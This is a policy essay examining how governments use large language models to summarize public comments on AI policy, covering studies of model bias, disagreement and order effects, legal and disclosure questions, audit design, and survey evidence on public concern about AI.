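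Agencies could instead remove names and jobs before an LLM summarizes the comments, and keep the originals for staff. This may be hard to automate. Kim and colleagues used two small LLMs to remove identifying details and check the results, but the text needed so many corrections that the researchers reviewed every comment by hand.

### Four models, four sets of themes

To rank concerns, an agency also has to sort the comments. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four LLMs (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium) 1,260 comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food aid benefits. Each model had to say whether a comment supported or opposed the rule and name its main argument in one or two words. The researchers repeated this with five differently worded instructions.

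All four models did well on the first task, with average accuracy between 92.7% and 95.6% on 150 comments that the researchers had labeled themselves. An agency that tested only this task would conclude that its choice of model hardly mattered.

Mistral Medium produced 137 themes on average, Llama 162, Gemini 232 and GPT-5.4 237. The average theme contains about nine comments when there are 137 themes and about five when there are 237, so the choice of model can change how large a concern looks.

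The models also named their themes differently. Two lists from different models shared about 3% of their theme names, while two lists from the same model, given differently worded instructions, shared 13%. These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because "small store burden" and "small business impact" count as different names. Najera and colleagues therefore also used software to group names with similar meanings. This only partly solves the problem, and the models still often disagreed.

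In one comment, a convenience store worker wrote that minimum stock requirements would leave perishable food to spoil. GPT-5.4 labeled this as a burden on small stores, Gemini as wasted inventory, and the other two models as an effect on small businesses. All of these labels are reasonable, but they could lead to different responses. An official who reads about waste might lower the minimum for fresh food, while one who reads about small businesses might exempt small shops.

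### What an expert's list did to the disagreements

Najera and colleagues then had the models choose from 17 categories that nutrition researchers had developed for an earlier study of the same docket. The table shows how often the models agreed before and after.

| How the four models labeled a comment | Models' own themes | Experts' list |
|---|---|---|
| All chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
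| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreed about support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppressed the disagreements without resolving them. Models with fewer labels to choose from will agree more often even if they understand the comments no better. The accuracy figures give this argument some support, since even with the list, Gemini's themes matched the researchers' own labels only 70% of the time and Mistral Medium's only 41%.

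Some of the original disagreement also arose because each model could name only one main argument. If a comment makes two points and two models each pick a different one, both may have interpreted it correctly. Letting the models assign several themes to each comment would show whether they identified the same points.

Officials need some list of themes, because they can't count themes that change with every model. The experts' list was better than one written in advance, because they read 303 of the comments first. But an LLM choosing from such a list can't report a concern that the list's creators didn't see. In a consultation on AI, a new kind of fraud might end up under "other" or in whichever category sounded closest.

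### What the human reader added

In a final test, the four LLMs and one person each labeled 40 comments independently. They then saw one another's labels and could change their own. The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of comments from each row of the table, so the set contained a larger share of difficult comments than a typical docket.

The person changed 21 of the 40 labels. Twelve of the new labels matched an idea that at least one LLM had suggested, and the other nine introduced an idea that no LLM had suggested. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each changed nine labels and introduced no new ideas.

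In one comment, a trainee dietitian in rural Wisconsin described families who lived far from shops. All the LLMs labeled the problem as access to food or nutrition, while the human reader chose food insecurity, which is slightly broader. One LLM helped the reader with another trainee's comment, about people who couldn't afford to eat well. It quoted a passage that convinced the reader that a label about poorer people was too narrow.

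This is weak evidence that people see things LLMs miss. Llama introduced 12 new ideas, three more than the person did. Najera and colleagues had only one human reader and didn't measure whether any of the new labels were better than the old ones. The test does show that seeing several labels can make a person reconsider, which won't happen if staff see only one model's answer and approve it.

### Can disagreement between models serve as a check?

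Najera and colleagues suggest running several models and having people read the comments on which the models disagree. In the test with the experts' list, the models disagreed about support or opposition, or chose at least three themes, for 266 of the 1,260 comments. One person spending five minutes on each could read them in about 22 hours. Canada's ministry already had four LLMs in its pipeline and could have made a similar comparison.

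Comparing answers from different models works best when the question has several plausible answers. Models agree much more often on narrow questions. In *DOCKET*, for example, a second LLM agreed with the first on 92.9% of 1,000 judgments about whether two passages matched. Fan and Yao used only GPT-5 in their study of EPA rules, and acknowledge that they didn't compare its labels with those of a different kind of model.

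Comparing models can't reveal a mistake they all make. All eight of Kim and colleagues' models preserved less of the street vendor's meaning, so an official who compared their summaries of that comment might have seen nothing wrong. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so four models that agree may provide little more evidence than one. To find shared errors, officials need to change the name on a comment and see whether the summary changes, or have someone read comments on which the models agree.

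### Which views disappear?

Officials often want one summary of hundreds of comments. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how well such summaries represent unusual opinions. For their dataset, DeliberationBank, they asked Americans ten questions about policy and society, collected 300 answers to each and had 18 LLMs summarize them.

People had to judge whether a summary represented their own view, but there were too many summaries for people to rate them all. Zhu and colleagues therefore collected 4,500 human evaluations and trained a small model to predict such ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's actual ratings, where 1 would be perfect. That was better than any general-purpose LLM they tried as a judge, but the predictions can still be far from how people would rate a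 summary.

Zhu and colleagues gathered 1,000 new answers to each of two questions and asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented people who said yes less well than it represented everyone else. On President Trump's tariffs, the gap was as large as 0.08, about the same as the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. On how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was only about 0.02. They think the tariff gap was larger because fewer people held minority views on that question.

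Another test covered all ten questions and used software to pick out opinions with unusual content. The average gap was about 0.036, compared with 0.001 for groups chosen at random. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an opinion that resembles few others will naturally be less similar to a summary of them all. The test in which people identified themselves doesn't have this problem.

A one-page summary of 1,000 comments has to leave some views out. Omitting rare ones helps a reader who wants to know what most people think, but an official looking for new AI risks needs to see them.

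Asking an LLM to list rare points separately might help, but Zhu and colleagues did not test any remedies. They suggest training models to give minority views more weight. They also found that summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, but not beyond that, so giving an LLM the whole docket at once may bring little benefit.

### Does the order of the comments matter?

LLMs sometimes use text in the middle of a long document less than text near the beginning or end. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) tested whether this affects which speakers a summary includes. They had five LLMs summarize 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches.

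A separate LLM read only the summary and wrote down what the summary reported about each speaker. Software then compared this with the original speech. If a summary attributed one politician's argument to another, the summary would score badly for both. Three experts checked the separate LLM's work for 30 speakers and judged 96% of it accurate.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers best. Two smaller models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favored the end of the debate and left out many speakers in the middle. GPT-5 showed little difference by speaking order. If agencies feed comments to an LLM in the order they arrived, a similar bias could leave some people underrepresented because of when they wrote.

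Summaries also represented speakers of less common languages less accurately, even when the LLM worked from the Parliament's official English translations. This could reflect flaws in those translations or in the scoring software, which works less well with smaller languages. Several models, particularly Claude, covered left-of-center parties more fully than other parties. The errors in covering those other parties were mostly omissions, with few misstatements. In a consultation on AI, such a bias could understate opposition to new rules if most of that opposition came from the right.

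Cunningham and colleagues first told the models to give every speaker equal attention, but this did not reduce the order bias. They then had the models summarize each speech separately, so no speech could disappear at the first step. Each summary listed the speech's issue, position, argument and proposal, and the models then combined the summaries. In a more elaborate version, the models also summarized all the positions together, then all the arguments and so on, before writing the final text.

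Working in steps reduced the order bias in all five models, and the elaborate version worked best, but it also made the Claude models and GPT-5 somewhat less accurate about the first speakers. The language and party gaps remained. Working in steps wouldn't remove the job effect either, because Kim and colleagues found it in summaries of single comments.

The evidence is mixed on whether the order of the input affects AI summaries. Zhu and colleagues warn about order bias in their abstract, but in their appendix they tested two models on up to 1,000 comments and found no consistent pattern. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) still cites their work as showing that order matters. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), changing whether a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article came first made little difference to news summaries by Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models.

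### Are newer models better?

The four studies tested different models and different remedies.

| Study | Models tested | Remedies tested |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4 and 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, Llama 3 and 3.3 | Two other instructions; the gap in meaning remained |
| Najera and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3, Mistral Medium | Experts' list; more agreement, but many themes still wrong |
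| Zhu and colleagues | 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | None |
| Cunningham and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, Phi-4, Gemma 3 | Instruction to be fair, which failed; working in steps, which reduced order bias |

The strongest of these models are no longer the best available, and newer results on the effect of order are encouraging. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the answer to a question at different places among 20 documents. In English, moving the answer changed GPT-5.2's accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for a very small model. The effect was sometimes larger in other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. It almost disappeared in models that reason at length before answering.

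Answering a question is easier to get right than summarizing, because the question specifies what to look for. A model could find a sentence about fraud anywhere in a docket when asked about it, yet omit fraud from a general summary. Better models also won't necessarily identify the same themes. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most advanced models in Najera and colleagues' study, produced the most themes.

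### Would human readers do better?

Human readers make mistakes too, and they may be more biased than LLMs in some respects. Kim and colleagues cite research in which employers were less likely to call back applicants with names associated with Black Americans, even when qualifications were identical. An official might also take a street vendor's letter less seriously than an analyst's. Nobody in the study gave the signed comments to human summarizers, so we don't know whether people would have done better.

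People agree well on narrow questions. The experts in Cunningham and colleagues' study agreed 93% of the time, on average, about whether the separate LLM's work was accurate and complete. Sorting comments into themes takes more judgment, and Najera and colleagues' reader changed more than half of the labels after seeing the alternatives. Najera and colleagues also cite a study of public feedback in Hamilton, New Zealand, in which ChatGPT was competitive with human coders at identifying people's positions but less consistent about themes. None of the four studies had several people independently sort the same docket, so they don't show how much of the models' disagreement is unavoidable.

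A team of human readers has an advantage over an LLM because their biases may differ. If ten people share the work and one of them dismisses street vendors, that person affects only a tenth of the comments, whereas an LLM with the same bias affects them all. But bias is easier to find in an LLM, because officials can give it the same comment under 32 names, while a human reader would notice the repetition after the second or third.

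### Do worse summaries change decisions?

None of these four studies measured whether a flawed summary changed an official's decision. Kim and colleagues say they don't know how officials use LLMs when processing comments. An official who also reads the original letters may make up for the summary's errors without noticing them.

There is some reason to expect AI summaries to affect how governments rank risks. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) cites research in which experts accepted LLMs' suggestions with little revision, and other research in which altered headlines influenced how groups made decisions. But accepting a suggested label is a smaller step than moving a risk up a government's list of priorities.

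A 1% loss of meaning is unlikely to change a ranking by itself. The choice of themes could change it more easily, as it did in the invented docket. Losing minority views is most dangerous when a harm is new and only a few people have reported it. An agency could test this by giving each of two groups of officials a different model's summary of the same docket, asking both groups to rank the risks, and then having them read a sample of the original comments to see whether they change their rankings.

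## What should governments disclose and check when AI reads the comments?

When someone challenges a US agency's rule in court, the court examines whether the agency considered the significant comments and gave reasons that connect the evidence to its decision. This test applies whether a person or an LLM read the comments. Suppose an agency drafts a rule requiring age checks on chatbots, and one commenter shows that children can pass them with a parent's phone. If an LLM leaves this comment out of its summary and the agency never answers it, a judge could strike down the rule without knowing that the agency used AI.

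In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel think that if the final rule is well supported and answers the major objections, a judge probably won't ask how the agency used AI unless something suggests that it relied on AI too heavily. But a judge who already doubts the agency's reasons may hold its use of AI against it.

Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, think the law requires more. Agencies that base rules on mathematical models must explain and defend the models' assumptions, and they argue that an agency using an LLM must likewise explain how it chose the model, what prompts it used and how it checked the results. They also cite a federal appeals court's warning that an agency may fail in its duty to consider comments if it relies on "severely skewed staff summaries". It is unclear how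 skewed a summary must be to breach that duty, but some cases would be easy. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, for example, proposed a process that allowed 0.01 seconds of review per comment, or less than two minutes for 10,000.

No court appears to have ruled on an agency's use of AI to read comments, and the closest case concerns grants. In 2025, DOGE staff asked ChatGPT whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters, according to Government Executive. The government ended more than 1,400 grants, and the prompts became public only because of a lawsuit. One employee said he had not defined DEI in his prompts and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term, Bloomberg (2026) reports. Similarly, an official who asks an LLM to find "substantive" comments without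 defining the word might not know how the LLM interprets it.

LLMs also create a new difficulty for judges, because nobody can fully trace how an LLM reached an answer, and its explanation may be inaccurate. In The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026), Arvind Salem adds that vendors' licenses often keep a model's design and training data secret even from the agency. These problems are serious when AI recommends a decision, such as whether to approve a drug, but they matter less when it summarizes comments, because a judge can compare the summary with the comments.

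Agencies delegated this work long before LLMs existed. Coglianese recalled that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories. One reason for an agency to publish an LLM's prompts, even if it never published its contractors' instructions, is that a careless prompt, like a biased LLM, can affect the analysis of every comment. Coglianese also told E&E News that the more AI informs major policy decisions, the more transparency and public input those decisions need.

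Courts rarely review requests for information, so disclosure rules and the government's own checks matter more for lists of AI priorities.

### What governments must disclose now

In the United States, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. An executive order from President Trump's first term also directs them to disclose relevant information about those uses. The Administrative Conference has suggested that openness can make agencies' AI systems more legitimate and easier to review, as Skerry recounts. The 2025 inventories list 3,611 uses, 445 of them "high-impact", according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). But a parent can't learn from a general description of a tool whether an agency used it to read her letter.

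The EPA tells commenters in a notice that it may use AI to identify substantive comments, sort their arguments by theme and summarize individual comments. It promises that people will draft the responses and base them on the comments themselves. But the notice doesn't name any dockets, so commenters can't tell from it whether AI will read their comments. PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments for High-Impact Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the agency has also refused to release impact assessments of its high-impact AI tools, and that two groups have appealed. The health department's Office of Head Start has been more open about its LLM analysis of comments on a proposed rule, for which *DOCKET* lists a public code repository.

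Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to publish an impact assessment before they use software to make or support decisions that affect people's rights or interests, such as whether someone gets a benefit. A consultation summary doesn't decide anyone's case, so the directive probably didn't require the ministry to disclose the four LLMs it used for the AI strategy. The government also began publishing a register of its AI systems in late 2025.

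The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires government departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect the public. The requirement is government policy, not statute. Whether it covers a tool that sorts comments, such as Consult, depends on how much officials rely on the results.

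### Publishing the prompts, categories and weights

Jones and Ünel want agencies to name the model and its vendor, describe its inputs and explain how staff reviewed the output. They would also let the public comment on these choices. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Ascher argues that officials who review an LLM's work should see the prompts, because LLMs tend to give users the answers those users seem to want.

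Caputo suggests grouping comments by issue and publishing any weights the software gives to different kinds of comments. For example, copies of a form letter could count as a sign of public concern but not as independent technical evidence. Weights can change a ranking as much as filters can. In the invented docket with 900 accounts of lost jobs and 450 company briefs, counting each brief three times would put compliance costs ahead of lost jobs by 1,350 to 900, and readers who didn't know about the weighting couldn't challenge it.

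Caputo would also require a "Model and System Dossier" recording each system's purpose, tests, error rates for different groups and later changes. If an agency completed the required audits, courts would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable, though challengers could still use the dossier to find flaws. This would give agencies a reason to test their tools. However, an agency can complete a dossier for a tool that works badly, and Caputo criticizes existing procedures for rewarding this kind of paperwork.

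Some advocacy groups are more worried. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warned in 2023 that biased AI tools could diminish the voices of particular communities, and that agencies could use AI to justify decisions they had already made. It wants Congress to set standards for accuracy and bias, and to ban tools that fail them if agencies can't reasonably fix the flaws. Public Citizen opposes using AI in rulemaking, but if agencies use it anyway, Skerry wants them to disclose when and how, label documents that AI helped write, and publish comparisons of AI and human work. Skerry also warns that properly verifying a rulemaking record compiled by AI could take longer than having experts compile it.

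### Testing a tool before buying it

An agency can run some tests cheaply before it signs a contract. Ascher suggests having an LLM summarize comments from an old rulemaking and comparing the result with the agency's own analysis. This test may overstate the LLM's ability, because the LLM could have seen the published analysis during training. The agency could also repeat the street vendor and financial analyst experiment on its own comments.

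Neither test requires the vendor to reveal how its model works. The contract should let the agency publish the results and require the vendor to announce changes to the model, since an update could change how the tool treats some commenters. LLMs can also give different answers to the same prompt, so Ascher recommends running important prompts more than once.

### An audit of 10,000 comments

Once the comments have arrived, staff can audit the LLM's work on a random sample. For example, if an LLM has assigned one theme to each of 10,000 distinct comments in a new docket, including 1,000 personal accounts of harm, staff could randomly choose 300 of the personal accounts and 300 of the other comments. Two people independently label each sampled comment without seeing the LLM's label, and a third settles any disagreements. Staff then count how often the LLM's label matches the final human label.

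| Type of comment (invented docket) | Number in docket | LLM correct in sample | Estimated correct in docket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | 1,000 | 180 of 300 (60%) | 600 |
| Other comments | 9,000 | 280 of 300 (93.3%) | 8,400 |
| All comments | 10,000 | | 9,000 (90%) |

The agency could truthfully report 90% accuracy even though the LLM mislabeled four in ten personal accounts. Personal accounts make up only a tenth of the docket, so they have little effect on the average:

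0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 93.3% = 90%

The Canadian ministry's 90% success rate could hide a gap this large.

Staff choose equal numbers from the two groups to get a reliable figure for the smaller one. An ordinary random sample of 600 would contain only about 60 personal accounts, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. With 300 accounts, the margin is about 5 points. Staff then have to weight each group's result by its share of the docket to find the overall accuracy. If they pooled the 600 comments, they would get 77%, which is too low.

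Staff should also check the human labels. If the two readers agreed on only 65% of the personal accounts, the list of themes might be a bigger problem than the LLM. They should also look at which themes the mislabeled accounts were put under. If most of the 400 were labeled "other", the harms they describe would look much rarer than they were.

At five minutes per comment, the two readers would need about 100 hours in total, roughly an eighth of the time one person would need to read the whole docket. If staff found the gap in the table, they could reread all 1,000 personal accounts in about 83 hours.

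A sample is good enough for ranking broad concerns but riskier for reviewing comments on a draft rule. If 20 of the other comments described a new kind of fraud, the sample would probably include one or none of them. A court can halt a rule over a single unanswered objection. Ascher also suggests checking whether the LLM's summary includes a sample of comments that staff have independently judged significant. If an agency has no practical way to verify the summary, Ascher thinks using an LLM may be inappropriate.

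### Letting commenters correct their labels

Commenters are well placed to notice when a label doesn't fit their comment. The Brennan Center wants people to receive notice and a chance to appeal if an agency decides that a bot sent their comment. Skerry wants complaint procedures for people who believe an AI-assisted decision has harmed them, and a human contact for technical errors.

An agency could extend these ideas to themes by sending each commenter the label and summary it gave their comment and allowing two weeks for corrections. A translator who wrote about both her lost work and her son's chatbot could then point out that the agency had recorded only the lost work.

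Trade associations would probably check the labels AI gave their comments more often than parents would, so relying only on commenters' corrections could make the results more accurate for companies than for everyone else. Staff can avoid this problem by checking a random sample of comments themselves.

### How California reported back

Governments can also tell commenters what they changed. In September 2024, California's governor asked three experts to lead a report on governing advanced AI. They published a draft in March 2025 with a feedback form and received over 60 submissions, mostly from academia, industry and civil society.

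In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) summarize this feedback without naming the people who sent it. They sort it into requests for clarification, criticisms, and topics outside the report's scope, such as the future of work. They then list the main changes they made to each section.

Unlike the Canadian summary, the one by Bommasani and colleagues makes disagreements easy to see. For example, commenters disagreed about whether rules should apply to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Some considered these thresholds necessary and others wanted them dismissed more strongly, but all acknowledged that they had significant flaws. In the final version, Bommasani and colleagues strengthened their criticism of relying on training compute alone.

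Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledge disagreeing with many of the criticisms, but they rarely explain why. Some commenters complained that the historical cases were mostly policy successes. The authors list several changes to that section, but don't mention adding failures or give a reason for leaving them out. They also write "several" or "many" comments instead of giving numbers, though the comments in 60 submissions would have been easy to count. A ministry with thousands of comments could improve on this format by listing each major point, how many people raised it, what changed and why.

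### What disclosure costs

Publishing more about comments can expose the people who wrote them. The EPA already posts most comments online, including personal details in the text. If it added a searchable label such as "child self-harm", anyone could find every family that had reported it. Agencies can avoid this by publishing only totals and error rates, and letting outside auditors see the individual labels in confidence.

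Checking for bias raises another privacy problem, because staff need to know something about the commenters. On the Regulations.gov form, commenters state whether they are an individual or an organization, and what type of organization, but not their race, age or job. An agency can compare error rates for individuals and trade associations, but not for younger and older people. Collecting more personal data from everyone would be intrusive and might discourage some people from commenting. An agency can still repeat the street vendor experiment, which needs no new personal data.

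Disclosure also makes the system easier to game. If an agency announces that its LLM treats comments containing data as substantive, a campaign organizer can add a statistic to every letter. Caputo expects well-resourced groups to be better than ordinary people at exploiting government AI systems. An agency could publish its categories and its rules for counting copies before the consultation opens, which would help everyone write a useful comment. It could withhold the exact prompts until the consultation closes. Jones and Ünel want the public to help improve the prompts, and this delay would limit the chance to do so. The agency would also have to change the prompts before the next consultation.

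Agencies may also worry that audits would give their opponents material for a lawsuit. If an audit found a 40% error rate for some comments, a company challenging the rule could cite it in court, so an agency might prefer not to measure the errors. Caputo's proposal to have courts reward audits is meant to overcome this reluctance. Agencies have much less reason to fear lawsuits over requests for information, so they could start publishing audits for those without waiting for courts to change how they review rules.

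## How can governments learn the views of people who do not comment?

Even if an LLM labels every comment correctly, self-selection remains a problem, because people usually write only if they care about the outcome.

### Why more comments don't help

Suppose a country has a million adults, half of them under 40, and 30% of all adults are worried about AI. The government asks for comments. Among adults under 40, 2% of the worried people write, but only 0.2% of the others do. Adults 40 and over are half as likely to write as younger adults with the same opinion.

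| Age group (invented) | Adults worried about AI | Comments from worried people | Comments from others | Worried share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 40% | 4,000 | 600 | 87% |
| 40 and over | 20% | 1,000 | 400 | 71% |
| Everyone | 30% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 83% |

If the government advertised the consultation and three times as many people in every group wrote, it would receive 18,000 comments, and 83% would still come from worried people. An official who mistook these for a random sample would calculate a margin of error of about half a percentage point, even though the 83% figure is 53 points too high.

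Officials could weight each age group by its share of the population. Adults under 40 sent 77% of the comments but make up half of the country, so each of their comments would count for less. This lowers the worried share only to 79%. Reweighting by age works if worried and unworried people of the same age are equally likely to comment. Here, worried people of every age are ten times as likely to comment as unworried people, and adding region to the weights wouldn't change that. Officials could correct the figure if they knew this ratio, but to learn it they would have to question people who didn't comment.

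California opened Engaged California, a digital program, to every resident in May 2026. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. Californians who did not participate may or may not share these priorities.

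### What surveys find about AI risk

A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen adults in the invented country would usually come within three percentage points of the true 30%. People can still refuse to answer, but many refuse before they learn what the survey is about, so opinions about AI have less effect on who takes part.

Polls that anyone can sign up for lack this advantage. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

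Roser compared five 2026 surveys with random samples, including one by Pew and one by Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In all five, more Americans were negative about AI than positive. Quinnipiac University Poll later asked about human survival in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults about the pace of development, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters.

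| Poll (2026) | What it asked Americans | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Whether more AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | How concerned they are about AI | 80% very or somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
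| Jain, May–June | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| Jain, May–June | Their two most important issues | 6% included AI |
| Labow, September | Whether AI is developing too quickly | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |

Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, while Quinnipiac asked about each separately. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% were concerned and 35% were excited, so at least 15% were both. Many of them would presumably choose "equally" in Pew's survey.

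Offering a middle answer also lowers the share of optimists. When Gallup offered one, 9% of Americans gave the positive answer about AI. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer when it asked whether AI would do more good or harm in people's daily lives, and 34% said more good.

The survival question asks only about what "could potentially" happen. A person can think a disaster is unlikely and still be very concerned about it because it would be so terrible, so the 73% who were concerned did not necessarily expect it to happen. In an older US survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organization, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%.

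Survey questions are most useful for setting priorities when people have to choose between risks. Eight in ten adults in Labow's survey wanted the US government to prioritize protecting workers, and eight in ten wanted it to prioritize keeping AI under human control, so officials can't tell from those answers which to do first. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose in September, more were worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%).

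Governments elsewhere can't assume these results apply to their own publics. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive about AI than negative in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled.

### What people conclude after discussion

A survey gives people a few seconds to think about each question. In a citizens' assembly, people invited by lottery receive evidence and question experts and one another before making recommendations.

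In March 2024, Taiwan brought together about 450 people online to discuss false information and AI, including scam advertisements with deepfakes of celebrities. The government texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and selected participants from those who volunteered, matching the population on characteristics such as age and region. The participants met in small groups. A large majority wanted platforms to verify who was paying for an advertisement and to share liability for victims' losses if they didn't. In July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with rules of both kinds.

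The timing suggests that the assembly had some influence, but online fraud was already a political problem and the government might have acted anyway. The lottery also chose only who received a text, and the recipients then decided whether to volunteer. If people who had lost money to scams were keener to volunteer, matching the members by age would not have removed that bias, for the same reason that reweighting failed in the invented country. Paying people to attend can help because it gives them a reason to come besides interest in the subject.

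Discussion can reveal distinctions that a survey question would miss. In 2019, two 18-person citizens' juries in Britain each spent five days considering whether an AI system should be able to explain its decisions, even if this made it less accurate. Organizers chose the jurors to resemble the wider population. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients, but considered explanations at least as important as accuracy for choosing job applicants to interview and offenders for rehabilitation. A poll asking "Should AI explain its decisions?" would probably have found a large majority in favor and missed this difference. The UK's data protection regulator, which helped organize the juries, published guidance in 2020 advising organizations to fit their explanations to the setting.

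Assemblies are too small to measure how common a view is. If 60% of 36 jurors agree, the margin of error is about 16 points, even with perfect random selection. Assembly members have also heard evidence that most people haven't, so their conclusions are a guide to what the public might think if it had time to hear the same evidence.

### Reaching people a survey would miss

Suppose an AI system has wrongly flagged one adult in 1,000 for fraud. A survey the size of Labow's would include about two such adults. Finding 100 would take 100,000 interviews.

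*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, gives examples of people officials might have to seek out. The committee heard about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and about AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Household surveys usually leave out prisoners. They might include a flagged worker, but the committee also found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them.

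Unions, prison charities, lawyers and community groups can put officials in touch with people who do not comment, and officials can then visit them. But a charity will introduce officials to its own clients, who may have had worse experiences than others or may have found better help. If a regulator can require an employer to list every worker its software flagged, the regulator can interview a random sample of those workers. The sample would show how common a problem is among flagged workers, and it would include people who never knew that software was involved.

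### How public and expert concerns differ

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also puts its questions to members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers they gave in April and May 2026 about the next 20 years in the United States.

| Expectation | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect will be positive | 57.5% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 48.6% |
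| AI will make people better at difficult decisions | 58.3% | 36.9% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 66.7% |

The public was more pessimistic than the experts about almost everything except relationships, about which both groups were pessimistic. Yet the public expected AI to change society less. On a ten-point scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8, the public's average forecast for AI by 2040 was 7.25 and the experts' was 8.06. The public's pessimism therefore doesn't seem to come from expecting more powerful AI. These figures need some caution because many of the public panelists had been unusually engaged participants in earlier research. The organizers weighted the panelists to match the US population, but weighting can't correct for their interest in the subject.

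*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites another study in which US voters considered society-wide risks from AI more likely and more serious than experts did, although both groups favored regulation. The public and experts may agree more about misuse. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed most often named weapons and cyberattacks as their top concern, which fits the public's greater fear of humans using AI to do harm.

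AI practitioners and the public differ more sharply on copyright. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 76 people who research or develop AI and 212 members of the public whether companies should be able to train AI on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Among the public, 90% were opposed and 4% in favor, compared with 64% and 31% of the practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may find licensing burdensome and may also profit from faster development. They recruited volunteers through email lists and social media, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, the results make it less likely that the many copyright comments on the US AI Action Plan came only from a few angry artists.

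People with similar forecasts can also want different policies. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that the median economist and the median member of the public both expected the US economy to grow 2.5% a year. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers in response to AI, but only 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. The public supported all three. Economists may know more about what a job guarantee would cost, but they have no special authority on how much security a society owes its workers.

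### Are survey answers thinly held?

Critics of polling argue that many people have barely thought about AI and make up an answer when a pollster calls. Jain's poll gives this argument some support, since a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but left AI out of their top two issues.

A little information can also change people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes 89 people who attended an event at Harvard. Their average estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe rose by six percentage points. Of the 35 who changed their estimate, 29 raised it. People who knew little about the subject started with about the same estimates as those who knew more, but ended with higher ones.

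Pew's results are evidence against the strongest version of this criticism. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Individuals may still have changed their minds in opposite directions, but answers invented on the spot would be unlikely to lean the same way in five differently worded surveys. People can also sincerely fear AI while worrying more about other things, such as rent.

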